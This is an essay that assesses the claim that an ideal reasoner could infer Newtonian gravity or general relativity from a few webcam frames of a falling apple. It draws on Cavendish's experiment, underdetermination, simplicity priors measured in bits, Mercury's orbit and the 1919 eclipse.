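titotal goes on to argue that two apples falling side by side are evidence against Newtonian gravity, because they visibly fail to approach each other. If the reasoner already knew the value of G, this would be wrong. The film would look the same with or without such a weak attraction, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. A reasoner that has seen nothing else doesn't know G, however, and the film does exclude very large values, above roughly 30 million times the true one. Suppose the reasoner had spread its probability for G evenly over twenty powers of ten and the film ruled out the top eight. The hypothesis that apples attract would keep 60 per cent of its weight, a loss of about 0.7 of a bit. So titotal is right about the direction of the evidence, but there is very little of it.

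### How Cavendish isolated the force

In *Experiments to Determine the Density of the Earth* (1798), Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls indoors. John Michell designed the experiment but died before he could try it. A six-foot wooden arm hung level from a thin wire, with a two-inch lead ball at each end. Two lead weights of about 158 kilograms hung close to the balls, on opposite sides of the arm, so that both turned the arm in the same direction. Cavendish noted where the arm settled, moved the weights to the other sides of the balls, and took half the difference between the two resting positions as the deflection.

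The weights pulled each ball only about a fifty-millionth as hard as the Earth did. But the Earth pulled equally on both ends of the level arm, so it couldn't turn the arm. Only the stiffness of the wire resisted the sideways pull, and Cavendish worked out the stiffness by timing the arm's swings, much as one can measure the strength of gravity by timing a pendulum.

He then had to keep everything else from moving the arm. He shut the apparatus in a room, moved the weights from outside with a cord and pulley, and read the arm's position through telescopes. He suspected magnetism and replaced the iron rods that held the weights with copper ones, but the deflection still kept growing for half an hour or more after he moved the weights. Gravity alone could not explain this.

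About a century later, the French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, a hypothesis makes predictions only in combination with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The entry's example is Uranus, which strayed from its predicted orbit. Astronomers kept Newton's law, rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they looked for another planet, called Vulcan, which doesn't exist.

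Cavendish tested the possible causes separately. He held the wire twisted for two or three hours to see whether it was slowly giving way, and found no sign that it was. He turned the weights half round, which would have reversed any magnetic pull, and the arm did not move. Nor did it move when he turned a pair of ten-inch magnets in their place. Finally he put lamps under the weights. The lead ended up barely warm, but the arm moved 14 divisions on his scale instead of about three, because the warm metal set the air inside the case moving. When he cooled the weights with ice, the deflection shrank over time instead of growing.

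An ideal reasoner watching a film of the apparatus would think of all these explanations and many more. But it couldn't heat the weights or swap them for magnets, so it would depend on somebody having done so on camera.

A webcam could have replaced the telescopes in Cavendish's experiment, although each swing of the arm took a quarter of an hour, so the frames would have to be minutes apart. With the first wire he tried, the attraction moved the end of the arm about three-quarters of an inch, or ten pixels in the webcam's picture. (The arm rotated a little over one degree. titotal gives 50 millionths of a degree, perhaps by confusing the rotation with the ratio of the forces.) Images of a falling apple lack evidence of the attraction between small objects because nothing in an ordinary fall cancels the Earth's pull or holds the air still.

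### What Newton could observe without an experiment

titotal says that an experiment like Cavendish's cannot happen by accident. In an orchard that is surely right. But Newton published his law more than a century before Cavendish's measurement, and much of the evidence for it came from bodies that nobody could move. Newton (1687), in Book 3 of the *Principia*, appeals to the fall of bodies near the Earth, the Moon's attraction to the Earth, the sea's attraction to the Moon, the planets' attraction to one another and the comets' attraction to the Sun. From these he generalises to all bodies by a rule of reasoning.

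Planets and moons move almost entirely under gravity, with almost no air resistance, and their distances vary enormously. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is, so rival laws that differ by only a few parts in 10 million over a metre make very different predictions for the Moon.

| How the pull depends on distance | Predicted acceleration of the Moon |
|---|---|
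| Constant | 9.8 m/s² |
| Falls as the distance | 0.16 m/s² |
| Falls as the square | 0.0027 m/s² |
| Falls as the cube | 0.000045 m/s² |

The Moon's distance and its 27.3-day orbit give an actual acceleration of 0.0027 m/s². These two rough numbers are therefore enough to settle a question that no webcam film of a falling apple could settle. Obtaining them required no experiment, which counts against titotal's emphasis on special equipment but supports the principle that the observations have to suit the question.

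### Why an inverse square might come naturally

Commenters who defended Yudkowsky replied that the reasoner might be able to work out how the pull varies with distance without measuring it. An influence that spreads evenly in all directions from a point, without loss, covers a sphere of area 4πr² at a distance r. At twice the distance it covers four times the area, so it is a quarter as strong. An inverse-square law is therefore the natural choice in three dimensions, and a reasoner that has inferred three dimensions from the apple's shape or shading could reach it without looking at the sky. In the discussion, titotal accepted that such a law would be worth considering, but asked what evidence there was that the force varied with distance at all.

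The spreading argument is a good reason to prefer the square to the cube. It gives no reason to prefer mass to a charge-like property, however, because the force between electric charges also follows an inverse-square law. It also gives an inverse-square law only for a small or distant source. If the source were an endless flat floor, the influence would have no room to spread sideways, and the pull would be the same at every height. To produce the observed acceleration, a floor with the Earth's average density would have to be about 4,200 kilometres thick. People have good reasons to reject such a floor, but a reasoner that has seen only a short stretch of level ground does not have them yet. If it applied the spreading argument to the ground it can see, it would infer a constant pull instead of the inverse-square law that the argument gives for a planet.

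### A world larger than the picture

The inverse-square law explains the apple's fall only if the reasoner supposes there is a planet below. titotal considers this implausible, since the unseen object must be about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in view, with its centre six or seven orders of magnitude further away. One commenter answered that any intelligent mind would assume the world continues beyond the edges of the picture, and that planets would not be a wild guess once it had thought of attraction between masses.

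The commenter has the better argument about size. A hypothesis doesn't become more complex because it mentions something big. Picking one power of ten out of sixty takes about six bits, whether the answer describes a pebble or a planet. The reasoner doesn't have to pick, because it can add up the probabilities of all the combinations of G, M and r that give 9.8, then use later evidence to narrow them down.

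The superintelligence could learn a little about the hidden object from a longer film. Under an inverse-square law, the apple's acceleration would rise by more than 3 per cent during a two-metre fall if the centre of attraction were less than about 130 metres below it. Setting air resistance aside, twenty frames could plausibly reveal that rise. If they showed no such rise, anything attracting the apple would have to be far outside the picture.

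"Every mass attracts every other mass, and there is a large one below" still takes more bits to state than "things accelerate downwards". Both fit the film equally well, so the shorter statement keeps its advantage.

### Ranking by simplicity

When the evidence can't decide between theories, an ideal reasoner can still use its prior to rank them by simplicity. But here that ranking seems to favour the wrong theory, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's claim. In the discussion, titotal remarked that someone who wanted to simulate an apple falling in a room would simply write F = mg, with g fixed at 9.8, and leave out Newton's law of gravitation.

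F = mg singles out one direction, "down", throughout the universe, while Newton's law treats all places and directions alike. A defender could argue that this makes F = mg less simple than it looks, and physicists are often right to take such symmetries very seriously. But the film has a preferred direction, and both theories have to account for it. F = mg includes the direction in the law, while Newton's theory includes it in the starting conditions, by specifying where the planet is. Specifying a direction to within a tenth of a degree takes about 20 bits in either case. Newton's law gains from its symmetry only if the prior penalizes a bit in the laws more than a bit in the starting conditions, and one apple gives no reason to do that.

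Newton's law is simple mostly because it explains so many things. It replaces separate rules for apples, tides, moons and comets with a single one, so it saves far more bits than it takes to state. When the only thing to explain is one apple, there are no separate rules to replace, and a constant pull is the simpler explanation, even though it wrongly predicts that the Moon accelerates towards us at 9.8 m/s².

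The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a deeper problem with relying on simplicity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* recounts. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before some future time t, and blue if nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

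The date in the definition of grue is not enough to rule it out, because a language that starts with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t and green otherwise) needs the date to define green. As with Neth's "gruesome" programming language, nothing in the form of the two languages shows which is better.

Goodman's answer was that people rightly rely on words with a long record of use in past predictions, a quality he called entrenchment. This works fairly well for physicists, who have long used attraction that falls off with the square of the distance to make good predictions about planets and electric charges. A machine seeing its first three frames has no such record, so it cannot use this answer. To the machine, a pull that is 9.8 m/s² near the camera and weaker elsewhere may even look rather like grue, and a pull that is 9.8 m/s² everywhere like green.

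### Disagreements that more data would settle

Philosophers call it underdetermination when several theories fit the same evidence. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes transient underdetermination, which new evidence could end, from permanent underdetermination, which would remain even with all possible evidence.

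Most of the rival laws that fit the apple's fall are transient rivals, meaning that further evidence can rule them out. The Moon's orbit refutes the constant pull and the inverse-cube law, and dropping a stone beside an apple tests whether the pull depends on what things are made of. Three frames of an apple include none of these observations, though a defender of Yudkowsky might take comfort that the laws are discoverable in principle.

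Some philosophers think their colleagues overstate underdetermination. Norton (2003) argues in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* that the general thesis, that all evidence necessarily underdetermines every theory, is little more than speculation that relies on an impoverished account of induction. Philip Kitcher replied to the thesis that people may keep their confidence in a theory until somebody produces a serious rival. Even if both are right, the apple claim fails if one particular film underdetermines one particular law. In this case the law has specific rivals, including a constant pull, which is about as serious as a rival can be.

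Another argument in the same literature partly supports Yudkowsky. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence already supported. In mechanics, for instance, the observations available to the followers of Aristotle and Descartes also supported the theories that later replaced theirs well, but nobody had thought of those theories yet. An ideal reasoner would never have this problem, because it starts with every computable hypothesis. History therefore suggests that a better mind could have reached some theories earlier and from less evidence, which is close to what Yudkowsky says about Einstein.

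It is unclear how much earlier. The scientists in Stanford's examples had centuries of observations of the sky, and the better theories were compatible with all of them. Thinking of every hypothesis also makes underdetermination worse in one respect, since the reasoner has to divide its probability among rivals that no human would have noticed.

### The same motions without a force

Permanent underdetermination is harder to find, but there are some examples in Newton's theory. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that Newton's laws make the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moves at a constant velocity. One could reply that a sensible version of the theory would not assign the universe a velocity.

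A more interesting case came from the mathematicians Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs, who rewrote Newton's gravity in the 1920s as a theory of curved spacetime. Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, sets out the two versions. In the ordinary one, matter of density ρ determines a gravitational potential φ through Poisson's equation,

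∇²φ = 4πGρ

and a falling body accelerates in the direction in which φ decreases most steeply:

acceleration = −∇φ

Here ∇φ is the steepness and direction of the slope of φ, and near the ground its size is 9.8 m/s². The geometrized version has no gravitational force. It moves ∇φ to the other side,

acceleration + ∇φ = 0

and treats the left-hand side as a measure of how far a path departs from being straight in a curved spacetime. A falling apple makes it zero, so the apple is following a straight path. An apple on a table has no acceleration, so for it the left-hand side is not zero, and the upward push of the table explains the departure. Matter now determines the curvature instead of a force, through an equation that closely resembles Poisson's.

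Andrzej Trautman proved in the 1960s that every arrangement of matter in the ordinary version of Newton's theory has a counterpart in the geometrized version in which freely falling bodies follow the same paths. The reverse also holds, under certain conditions on the curvature. No film, however long, could favour one version over the other, and neither could observations of the Moon or Cavendish's experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Earman counts this as a genuine case of theories that no evidence can separate, unlike artificial cases involving deceiving demons.

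The reverse translation has more than one answer. If we add a pull that is the same everywhere in space to any gravitational field, and change the standard of unaccelerated motion to compensate, all the paths stay the same. A perfectly uniform pull and a perfectly uniform acceleration of everything are therefore indistinguishable within Newton's own theory, and the geometrized version represents them as one situation. The Earth differs from titotal's spaceship only because its pull is not perfectly uniform, and over a two-metre fall the difference comes to less than a thousandth of a pixel.

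Philosophers disagree about whether the two versions are different theories. Clark Glymour held that they are, because one geometrized description corresponds to many ordinary ones. Weatherall replies that physicists commonly take descriptions that differ only in such ways to represent the same physical situation. If the ordinary theory is read that way, the two versions are equivalent, even though the geometrized one appears to describe spacetime as curved and the ordinary one as flat.

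A reasoner that aims to predict things doesn't need to choose between the two versions, since they give the same answers about everything it might ever see, but the transient rivals would mislead it. A machine that settled on the constant pull would predict the motion of apples well and that of satellites very badly. This is the kind of failure titotal has in mind in asking whether knowledge from the frames could be used.

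The equivalence does help the apple claim in one way. The philosopher David Malament notes in *Classical General Relativity* that several features once thought unique to relativity, including curved spacetime, also belong to Newton's theory in its geometrized form. An ideal reasoner that had somehow arrived at Newton's law would therefore also have a theory of gravity as curvature without needing further observations, but it would have no evidence that the curvature was more than a way of writing the law down.

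## General relativity as a hypothesis under consideration

In Newton's theory, curvature is an optional way of writing the law. In Einstein's it has consequences of its own, so the two theories predict slightly different motions. Near a body of mass M and radius R, the relative size of the difference is about

GM/(Rc²)

where c is the speed of light. At the Earth's surface this ratio is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or seven parts in ten billion.

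### Newton against Einstein in bits

In the webcam film, the second difference is 5.9 pixels, so Einstein's correction to it is about four billionths of a pixel. The measurement error is 0.24 pixel. When two hypotheses predict values that differ by a small amount d, and the errors follow a bell curve of typical size σ, the average evidence from one measurement is

0.72 × (d/σ)² bits

Here that comes to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits. A single bit would take more than ten million years of footage.

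Even this is too generous, because it assumes that the reasoner already knows what acceleration Newton's law predicts. The reasoner has to measure the acceleration from the same film, and a correction of seven parts in ten billion looks exactly like the effect of a very slightly heavier Earth. The part of the correction that a heavier Earth could not explain depends on the apple's speed. By the third frame the apple is moving at 0.65 metres per second, and the square of that speed divided by c² is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The film therefore does not change the prior odds between the two theories.

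titotal concludes that there is no reason to consider general relativity when simpler physics explains everything the machine has seen. A physics-minded critic in the comments replied that this assumes what it needs to show. Both theories predict an attraction very close to GMm/r², so even a reasoner that had somehow observed the inverse-square law would have no evidence for Newton over Einstein. titotal had treated Newton's theory as the default and asked relativity to overcome it. The critic was right about the evidence, which means that the prior has to settle the ranking, and the two of them went on to argue about which theory is simpler.

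### The equivalence principle

One of titotal's alternatives to Newton's law is an accelerating spaceship, which Einstein saw as a clue to a better law of gravity. Since everything falls at the same rate, a person in a closed room can't tell whether gravity is pulling things down or the room is accelerating upwards. MathPages' *Controversies Over the Equivalence Principle* quotes Einstein's statement that "we are not in a position to decide by experiments" between the two. In 1918 he made the stronger claim that inertia and gravity are "identical in nature". On this view, no force is needed to explain free fall.

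A reasoner might well find general relativity's account of free fall attractive, because it replaces an unexplained coincidence, the equality of the mass that resists a push and the mass on which gravity pulls, with a principle. But one apple doesn't show that stones and feathers fall at the same rate. The geometrized version of Newton's theory also treats free fall this way, so the principle favours curved spacetime over a force, but doesn't favour Einstein's version over Newton's.

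The equivalence principle holds only in a region small enough for gravity to be uniform. Curvature shows up as differences in gravity from place to place, and these are far too small to see within the webcam's picture. An accelerating spaceship in flat spacetime would reproduce every effect of gravity that the webcam can resolve, with no attracting masses and no equations for curvature. So a reasoner that had already worked out special relativity (Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, which leaves gravity out) could explain the film with an accelerating camera and no theory of gravity. Special relativity is a simpler rival to general relativity than Newton's law is, and the film cannot rule it out.

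### Counting the symbols

The argument that general relativity is a simple theory starts from how briefly it can be written. *Differential Geometry*, a set of Harvard University course notes, states it in two short equations, one for how matter curves spacetime and one for how things move through it. In the comments under Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Einstein's Arrogance*, Tom McCabe wrote the first equation as G = 8πT, where G measures curvature and T measures matter and energy. A commenter named Scott objected that G and T take a full page to write out, and that by McCabe's standard every equation is simple, since every equation has the form A = B. McCabe replied that any theory looks complicated in the wrong notation, and wrote Maxwell's laws of electricity and magnetism in four ways to show this.

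The fair thing to count is the equation together with the definitions it needs. For general relativity these are:

Γᵏᵢⱼ = ½gᵏˡ(∂ᵢgⱼₗ + ∂ⱼgᵢₗ − ∂ₗgᵢⱼ)

Rᵢⱼ = ∂ₖΓᵏᵢⱼ − ∂ⱼΓᵏᵢₖ + ΓᵏₖₗΓˡᵢⱼ − ΓᵏⱼₗΓˡᵢₖ

Rᵢⱼ − ½gᵢⱼgᵏˡRₖₗ = κTᵢⱼ

ẍᵏ = −Γᵏᵢⱼẋⁱẋʲ

Each small letter runs over the four dimensions, and a letter that appears twice in a term means adding up the four cases. The metric, g, gives the separation in space and time between neighbouring events, and ∂ stands for a rate of change. The first line describes how the metric varies from place to place, the second uses that to calculate the curvature, the third is Einstein's law, and the fourth gives the motion of a falling body.

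Scott had a point about how long the equations are on the page. Written out in full, each entry of Rᵢⱼ has about 4,800 terms before anything cancels. titotal made the same complaint, that the short form "gets ugly fast" when expanded. However, a program can state the rule once and loop over the indices, so the extra terms take computing time but add hardly any description length.

The four lines contain 94 symbols, counting each small letter as one. Newton's theory in the same notation takes 15 (∂ᵢ∂ᵢφ = κρ and ẍᵢ = −∂ᵢφ), and a constant pull takes five (ẍᵢ = gᵢ, where gᵢ is now a fixed arrow pointing down). With an alphabet of 32 symbols, each symbol takes five bits. The last column of the table is for a language that already has commands for the curvature G and for straight paths, which shortens general relativity to Gᵢⱼ = κTᵢⱼ and Dẋᵏ = 0.

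| Theory | Plain language | Language with curvature built in |
|---|---|---|
| Constant pull | 25 bits | 25 bits |
| Newton's gravitation | 75 bits | 75 bits |
| General relativity | 470 bits | 65 bits |

This crude measure leaves out the description of matter and everything between the laws and the pixels, but it gives an idea of how much depends on the choice of language. In the plain language, the prior favours Newton over Einstein by 395 bits, or about 10¹¹⁹ to 1, while in the other it favours Einstein by ten bits, or about a thousand to one, which is more than Yudkowsky asked for.

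titotal's critic wanted something like the second language. A superintelligence would have spent the equivalent of many lifetimes on the mathematics of curved spaces, the critic argued, and its basic constructions would be second nature. The critic also suspected titotal of stacking the deck by treating flat space as free while charging for curved space. This is a serious objection. To state in general terms that a space is flat, one has to say that its curvature is zero, and that takes the same definitions of curvature. In that setting Newton's theory is arguably the clumsier one, because it needs a separate measure for time and for distance where Einstein's needs a single metric for both.

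A programmer who stores positions as lists of numbers needs very little extra code to describe flat space, because Pythagoras' theorem is enough to calculate distances. A mind that has studied curved spaces for a thousand years can recall their definitions instantly, but the definitions are no shorter if it ranks hypotheses by length in its original language. To shorten them, it would have to change the language to build in what it had studied, and pure mathematics contains a great many other structures that it could have built in instead.

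### Equations and the code that solves them

titotal had also argued that Newton's theory is easier to compute, and that for an apple in a room F = mg is easier still. The critic replied that this confuses two kinds of prior, one that prefers hypotheses that run quickly and one that prefers hypotheses that are short. Anyone who simulates an apple has to round its position to some smallest unit, but nobody concludes that positions in nature come in units of that size. Physicists regard the theory of the strong nuclear force as very elegant even though they have no general method for computing what it predicts.

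The critic is right that speed doesn't matter in Solomonoff induction. But its hypotheses are programs that print pixels, so an equation without code to solve it isn't yet a hypothesis. In another online discussion, a defender of the apple claim put general relativity at a few thousand bits and also at under 500 lines of Python. At 30 characters a line, 500 lines come to 120,000 bits before compression. If that is anywhere near right, most of the program's length is in the solver, which favors Newton's theory because it needs a much simpler one.

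### How unique the equations are

McCabe also argued that nobody could sensibly modify G = 8πT, because gravity should vanish when matter does and the curvature has to be the same in every coordinate system. Another commenter noted that G, T and the metric are the only suitable quantities. A third replied with a list of alternatives that physicists have studied, including theories with more complicated functions of the curvature. This commenter also pointed out that Einstein had tried setting R equal to T before he found the right combination.

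The mathematics mostly supports McCabe. David Lovelock proved in 1971 that in four dimensions G and the metric are the only possible ingredients on the left-hand side, provided that the equations conserve energy and momentum and contain nothing beyond second rates of change. Dropping the last condition allows the alternatives. The physicist Matt Strassler explains that they seldom matter because gravity is so weak, which is also why the equations are so simple. He adds that their elegance depends on ignoring the puzzle of dark energy, which requires an extra term.

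Yudkowsky was unimpressed by the idea that the answer was forced, replying that if it was so obvious, "it makes you wonder why Einstein took ten years". One commenter agreed with McCabe about the equations but conceded that choosing the geometrical framework was "where all the bits had to go". That seems right to me, and the same choice separates the two columns of the table.

### A speed limit that the apple does not show

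General relativity contains a constant that Newton's theory lacks, the maximum speed c, and a falling apple gives no evidence that such a limit exists. Einstein got the idea from electromagnetism. Maxwell's equations give light a definite speed, and experiments had found no change in that speed when the observer moved. titotal eventually granted that relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew all this. A machine with three frames doesn't know it, and has no reason to prefer special relativity's rules for converting one observer's measurements into another's, since they are longer than Newton's. The critic agreed that relativity is much more natural once there is strong evidence for special relativity, and explicitly declined to defend the three-frame claim.

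Something can be said for the speed limit without any light. In 1910 Vladimir Ignatowski derived the conversion rules from symmetry alone. Suppose that all places, times and directions are alike, and that the laws are the same for everyone who moves at a steady speed. For two observers with relative speed v, the rules must then have the form

x′ = (x − vt)/√(1 − kv²)

t′ = (t − kvx)/√(1 − kv²)

with one unknown constant k. If k is zero, these are Newton's rules. If k is positive, there is a speed limit of 1/√k. So an ideal reasoner that cared about symmetry would find special relativity next door to Newton's mechanics, and would need evidence to decide between them. The film excludes only speed limits below a few metres per second. But zero is the simplest value that k can have, and the formulas get shorter when it is zero, so the prior still leans towards Newton.

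In a sequence of steps Yudkowsky once described, the superintelligence infers a universal speed limit because it objects to action at a distance. People have made objections of this kind without new data. One of titotal's critics cited Leibniz, who complained that Newton's absolute position in space made no difference to anything observable. Such objections are reasonable grounds for considering other theories, but they don't lead directly to Einstein's, and in this case there was a simpler alternative.

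Gunnar Nordström, a Finnish physicist, published a rival theory of gravity in 1913. It obeys special relativity, has no action at a distance and makes everything fall at the same rate. It has one unknown quantity at each point, while Einstein's theory has ten, and it predicts the fall of an apple as well as Einstein's does. A reasoner that got as far as seeking a relativistic theory of gravity and chose the simplest would probably have picked Nordström's.

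Nordström's theory also weakens the argument from quantum field theory, which titotal's critic also raised. In quantum field theory, forces come from the exchange of particles, and each kind of particle has a fixed spin. A massless particle of spin 1, such as the photon, makes like charges repel, so it can't produce a universal attraction, but a particle of spin 2 can. Between the 1950s and 1970, several physicists, including Steven Weinberg and Stanley Deser, worked out that if such a particle has no mass and interacts consistently with everything, including itself, it has to obey Einstein's equations at everyday energies. A reasoner that already had quantum field theory could therefore reach general relativity much more easily. But spin 0 also gives an attraction, and it leads to a theory like Nordström's. Quantum field theory also combines quantum mechanics with special relativity, so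 the reasoner would need some reason other than the apple's fall to believe it.

### The evidence Einstein had

If the film can't point to general relativity, Einstein must have had other evidence that did. *Einstein's Arrogance* begins with his remark that if the eclipse observations of 1919 had gone against him, he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends the remark by arguing that Einstein needed most of the evidence just to think of the theory. Picking out one hypothesis from 100 million, for example, takes about 27 bits of evidence. It would be a strange coincidence if Einstein had needed 29.3 bits to find the theory and had exactly 29.5, so he probably had plenty to spare.

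The economist Robin Hanson objected that most theorists are sure of their theories and wrong, so Einstein might just have been lucky. Yudkowsky answered that Einstein had already been "lucky" once, with special relativity. Also, if a hundred physicists each guessed at random and history remembered the one who was right, that luck would account for fewer than seven of the 27 bits. But those who accuse Einstein of arrogance can fairly reply that he could have had enough evidence to find the theory without knowing that he had reasoned correctly from it.

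The argument is persuasive about Einstein but harder to apply to the apple, because three frames contain no evidence that distinguishes general relativity from a constant pull. *Einstein's Speed* says that Einstein looked at the other laws of physics and inferred what kind of law gravity was likely to obey. Yudkowsky calls this learning the character of physical law, and insists that it was still a way of using data. Einstein had Maxwell's equations, special relativity, the conservation of energy and momentum, and the equality of the two kinds of mass.

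Some of this evidence was very strong. By 1889 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had compared the fall of different materials and found no difference as large as one part in 20 million. That result favours a theory that requires equality over one that allows any difference up to 100 per cent by about 24 bits. A webcam film of a stone and an apple falling side by side would give about four. Einstein also knew from two centuries of astronomy that his equations had to reproduce the inverse-square law almost exactly. Most importantly, special relativity forbids any influence from travelling faster than light, but Newton's gravity acts instantly, so Einstein had good grounds to reject Newton's theory before he considered any fact about gravity that it got wrong.

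Historians disagree about how Einstein got from there to the equations. Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, argues that the young Einstein distrusted mathematical simplicity and learned to rely on it from this episode, after ignoring it had delayed him by three years and nearly let somebody else publish first. Smolin (2015), in *Lessons from Einstein’s 1915 discovery of general relativity*, rejects as a myth the idea that beautiful mathematics led him there, and credits physical insights that came from wanting a coherent story about nature. Neither account gives much reason to think the machine could do the same. If Norton is right, Einstein learned even his trust in simple equations from experience. Smolin's account has him making several well-tested ideas fit together, and someone who has only seen an apple fall wouldn't have those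 ideas to work with.

The history of the mathematics gives Yudkowsky more support. Stachel (2006) argues in *The Story of Newstein* that everything needed for the modern notion of "straight" paths in a curved geometry was available by the last third of the nineteenth century, and that it was an accident that nobody developed the notion until the 1910s. A quicker civilisation could surely have had the tools decades earlier.

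Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* goes too far in crediting Einstein with years of armchair reasoning without a mistake that took more evidence to correct. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann published equations that were wrong, and Einstein defended them for two years. He and Michele Besso used them to calculate an effect in Mercury's orbit and got 18 arcseconds a century, where astronomers had found more than 40. Einstein later listed this discrepancy among his reasons for abandoning the equations. Mercury was therefore more than the final check that Yudkowsky describes, though he qualified his account with "AFAIK".

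### Mercury and the eclipse

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns. (An arcsecond, the unit astronomers use for this, is 1/3,600 of a degree.) The pull of the other planets explains most of the turning, but not all. Urbain Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds a century in 1859, and Simon Newcomb corrected it to 43 in 1882. titotal prints the older figure. General relativity gives an extra turn per orbit of

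6πGM/(a(1 − e²)c²)

where M is now the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how far it is from a circle. For Mercury this is about a tenth of an arcsecond, and 415 orbits a century bring it to 43. The formula has nothing to adjust. Nordström's theory gives about seven arcseconds in the wrong direction, so Mercury counts heavily against it.

How strongly Mercury's orbit favors relativity depends on the rival theory. Newcomb's uncertainty was about two arcseconds, so Newton's theory alone misses by about 20 times that and loses by hundreds of bits. But astronomers could add an unseen planet or slightly change the inverse-square law. If such an adjustment could have produced anything from zero to 100 arcseconds, relativity gains only about four bits by predicting 43, plus the number of bits needed to describe the adjustment.

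Yudkowsky imagines other Earths where physicists kept patching Newton's physics, with one correction for Mercury and another for clocks that run fast in aeroplanes, until somebody unified the corrections into Einstein's equations. People there would say that not even a perfect Bayesian could have found the theory from Mercury alone. The thought experiment is a good reply to anyone who thinks our physicists took the shortest path, but it doesn't show that the theory could be found without evidence from Mercury or light and without knowing any other physical law.

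The second test was the bending of starlight. In 1911, using little more than the equivalence principle, Einstein predicted that light grazing the Sun would bend by a little under 0.9 arcseconds, about what Newton's theory gives if light consists of ordinary particles. The finished theory doubled this to 1.75, because space is curved as well as time. Nordström's theory predicts no bending. Stars near the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse, so British astronomers went to Sobral in Brazil and the island of Príncipe in May 1919. One telescope at Sobral gave 1.98 arcseconds, with a quoted error of 0.12, and Arthur Eddington's plates from Príncipe gave 1.61, with an error of 0.30. Taken at face value, the first result favours 1.75 over 0.87 by about 27 bits and the second by about two.

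A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to the smaller prediction, but the astronomers set it aside because the Sun's heat seemed to have spoiled its focus. For this reason some people think the expeditions proved very little, and *Einstein's Speed* reports that the measurement favoured relativity "essentially by luck". That is probably too harsh, because when astronomers at Greenwich remeasured the doubtful plates in 1979 with a modern machine, they got 1.55 arcseconds with an error of 0.34. But the 27 bits are certainly an overestimate, because they leave out errors that affect every plate from a telescope in the same way.

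Nobody had noticed this bending before Einstein predicted it. Astronomers knew from his prediction where to point their telescopes and how small a shift to look for. A defender of the apple claim has suggested instead that astronomers had already seen it and lacked an explanation, and that any picture of the night sky contains it. In a webcam picture that covers 40 degrees from top to bottom, the shift is about a seventy-fifth of a pixel (1.75 arcseconds) for a star at the very edge of the Sun, and smaller for stars that appear farther from it.

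### Odds that would make the claim true

Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be "under direct consideration", and the table of description lengths gives a rough idea of how probable the theory would be. The film can't distinguish general relativity from a constant pull, so their prior odds don't change. If the constant pull ends up with a tenth of the total probability and both theories need equally long bridge rules, the probability of general relativity depends on how much longer its description is. In the language with curvature built in, it is 40 bits longer than the constant pull, which gives it about one chance in 11 trillion. In the plain language it is 445 bits longer, which gives it about one chance in 10¹³⁵.

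These figures also limit how many hypotheses a machine would have to track. Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so at most 11 trillion hypotheses can each have a probability of one in 11 trillion or more. A machine that tracked the 11 trillion most probable hypotheses would be certain to include general relativity. At 65 bits each, they would take up about 90 terabytes, which a few large hard disks could hold. On the plain-language figure, the machine would have to track more hypotheses than there are atoms in the observable universe to be certain of including general relativity.

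The apple claim could therefore be literally true of a machine that started with the right geometry, if giving general relativity a probability of one in 11 trillion counts as considering it. One in a hundred is nearer to what a physicist would mean by "consideration". To reach that probability, even this machine would need about 37 more bits of evidence, which would have to come from something other than the apple's fall.

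## What light, grass and the camera itself could reveal

The rest of the picture is the obvious place to look for that evidence. A law of motion can save at most about 38 bits by the third frame, but a rule about light applies to every pixel. A theory of shading that saved one bit on each of the apple's 1,450 pixels would save nearly forty times as much in a single frame.

One commenter under titotal's post concluded that the apple's fall supplies only a tiny share of the useful data. The commenter proposed that the superintelligence would instead work out Maxwell's equations from the effects of light on the apple, then use them to derive special relativity and beyond. This is probably the best version of the apple claim, because a machine that knew Maxwell's equations would have the same reason as Einstein to doubt Newton's gravity.

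### From shadows to a theory of light

Shadows are the easiest clue to use. The Sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so if an apple is a metre above the ground, the edge of its shadow blurs over about 9 millimetres, or five pixels in the webcam's picture. The reasoner could work out the light source's apparent width from this blur. To judge its distance, the reasoner could compare the shadows of two apples half a metre apart. A lamp 1.3 kilometres overhead would cast the shadows about 0.4 millimetres, or a fifth of a pixel, further apart than the apples themselves. If the reasoner could measure the gap that precisely and found no difference, the source would have to be at least 1.3 kilometres away, and therefore at least 12 metres wide. This supports the commenters who thought a reasoner would readily believe in huge things outside the picture. But nothing in the shadows connects the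 bright object overhead with the pull towards the ground.

Water drops on the apple could reveal how light bends when it enters water. If light meets the surface at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues at an angle r, then sin i = n sin r, where n is about 1.33. In the webcam's picture, a 3-millimetre drop is less than two pixels wide, too small to be of much use. In a close-up with the apple 800 pixels wide, the drop would be 30 pixels wide, and an ideal reasoner could plausibly recover the rule from how it distorts the view of the skin beneath.

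The law of refraction leaves open what light is. Newton explained refraction with particles that speed up in water and Huygens with waves that slow down, and both explanations give the same formula. The question stayed open until 1850, when Léon Foucault used a spinning mirror to show that light travels more slowly in water than in air.

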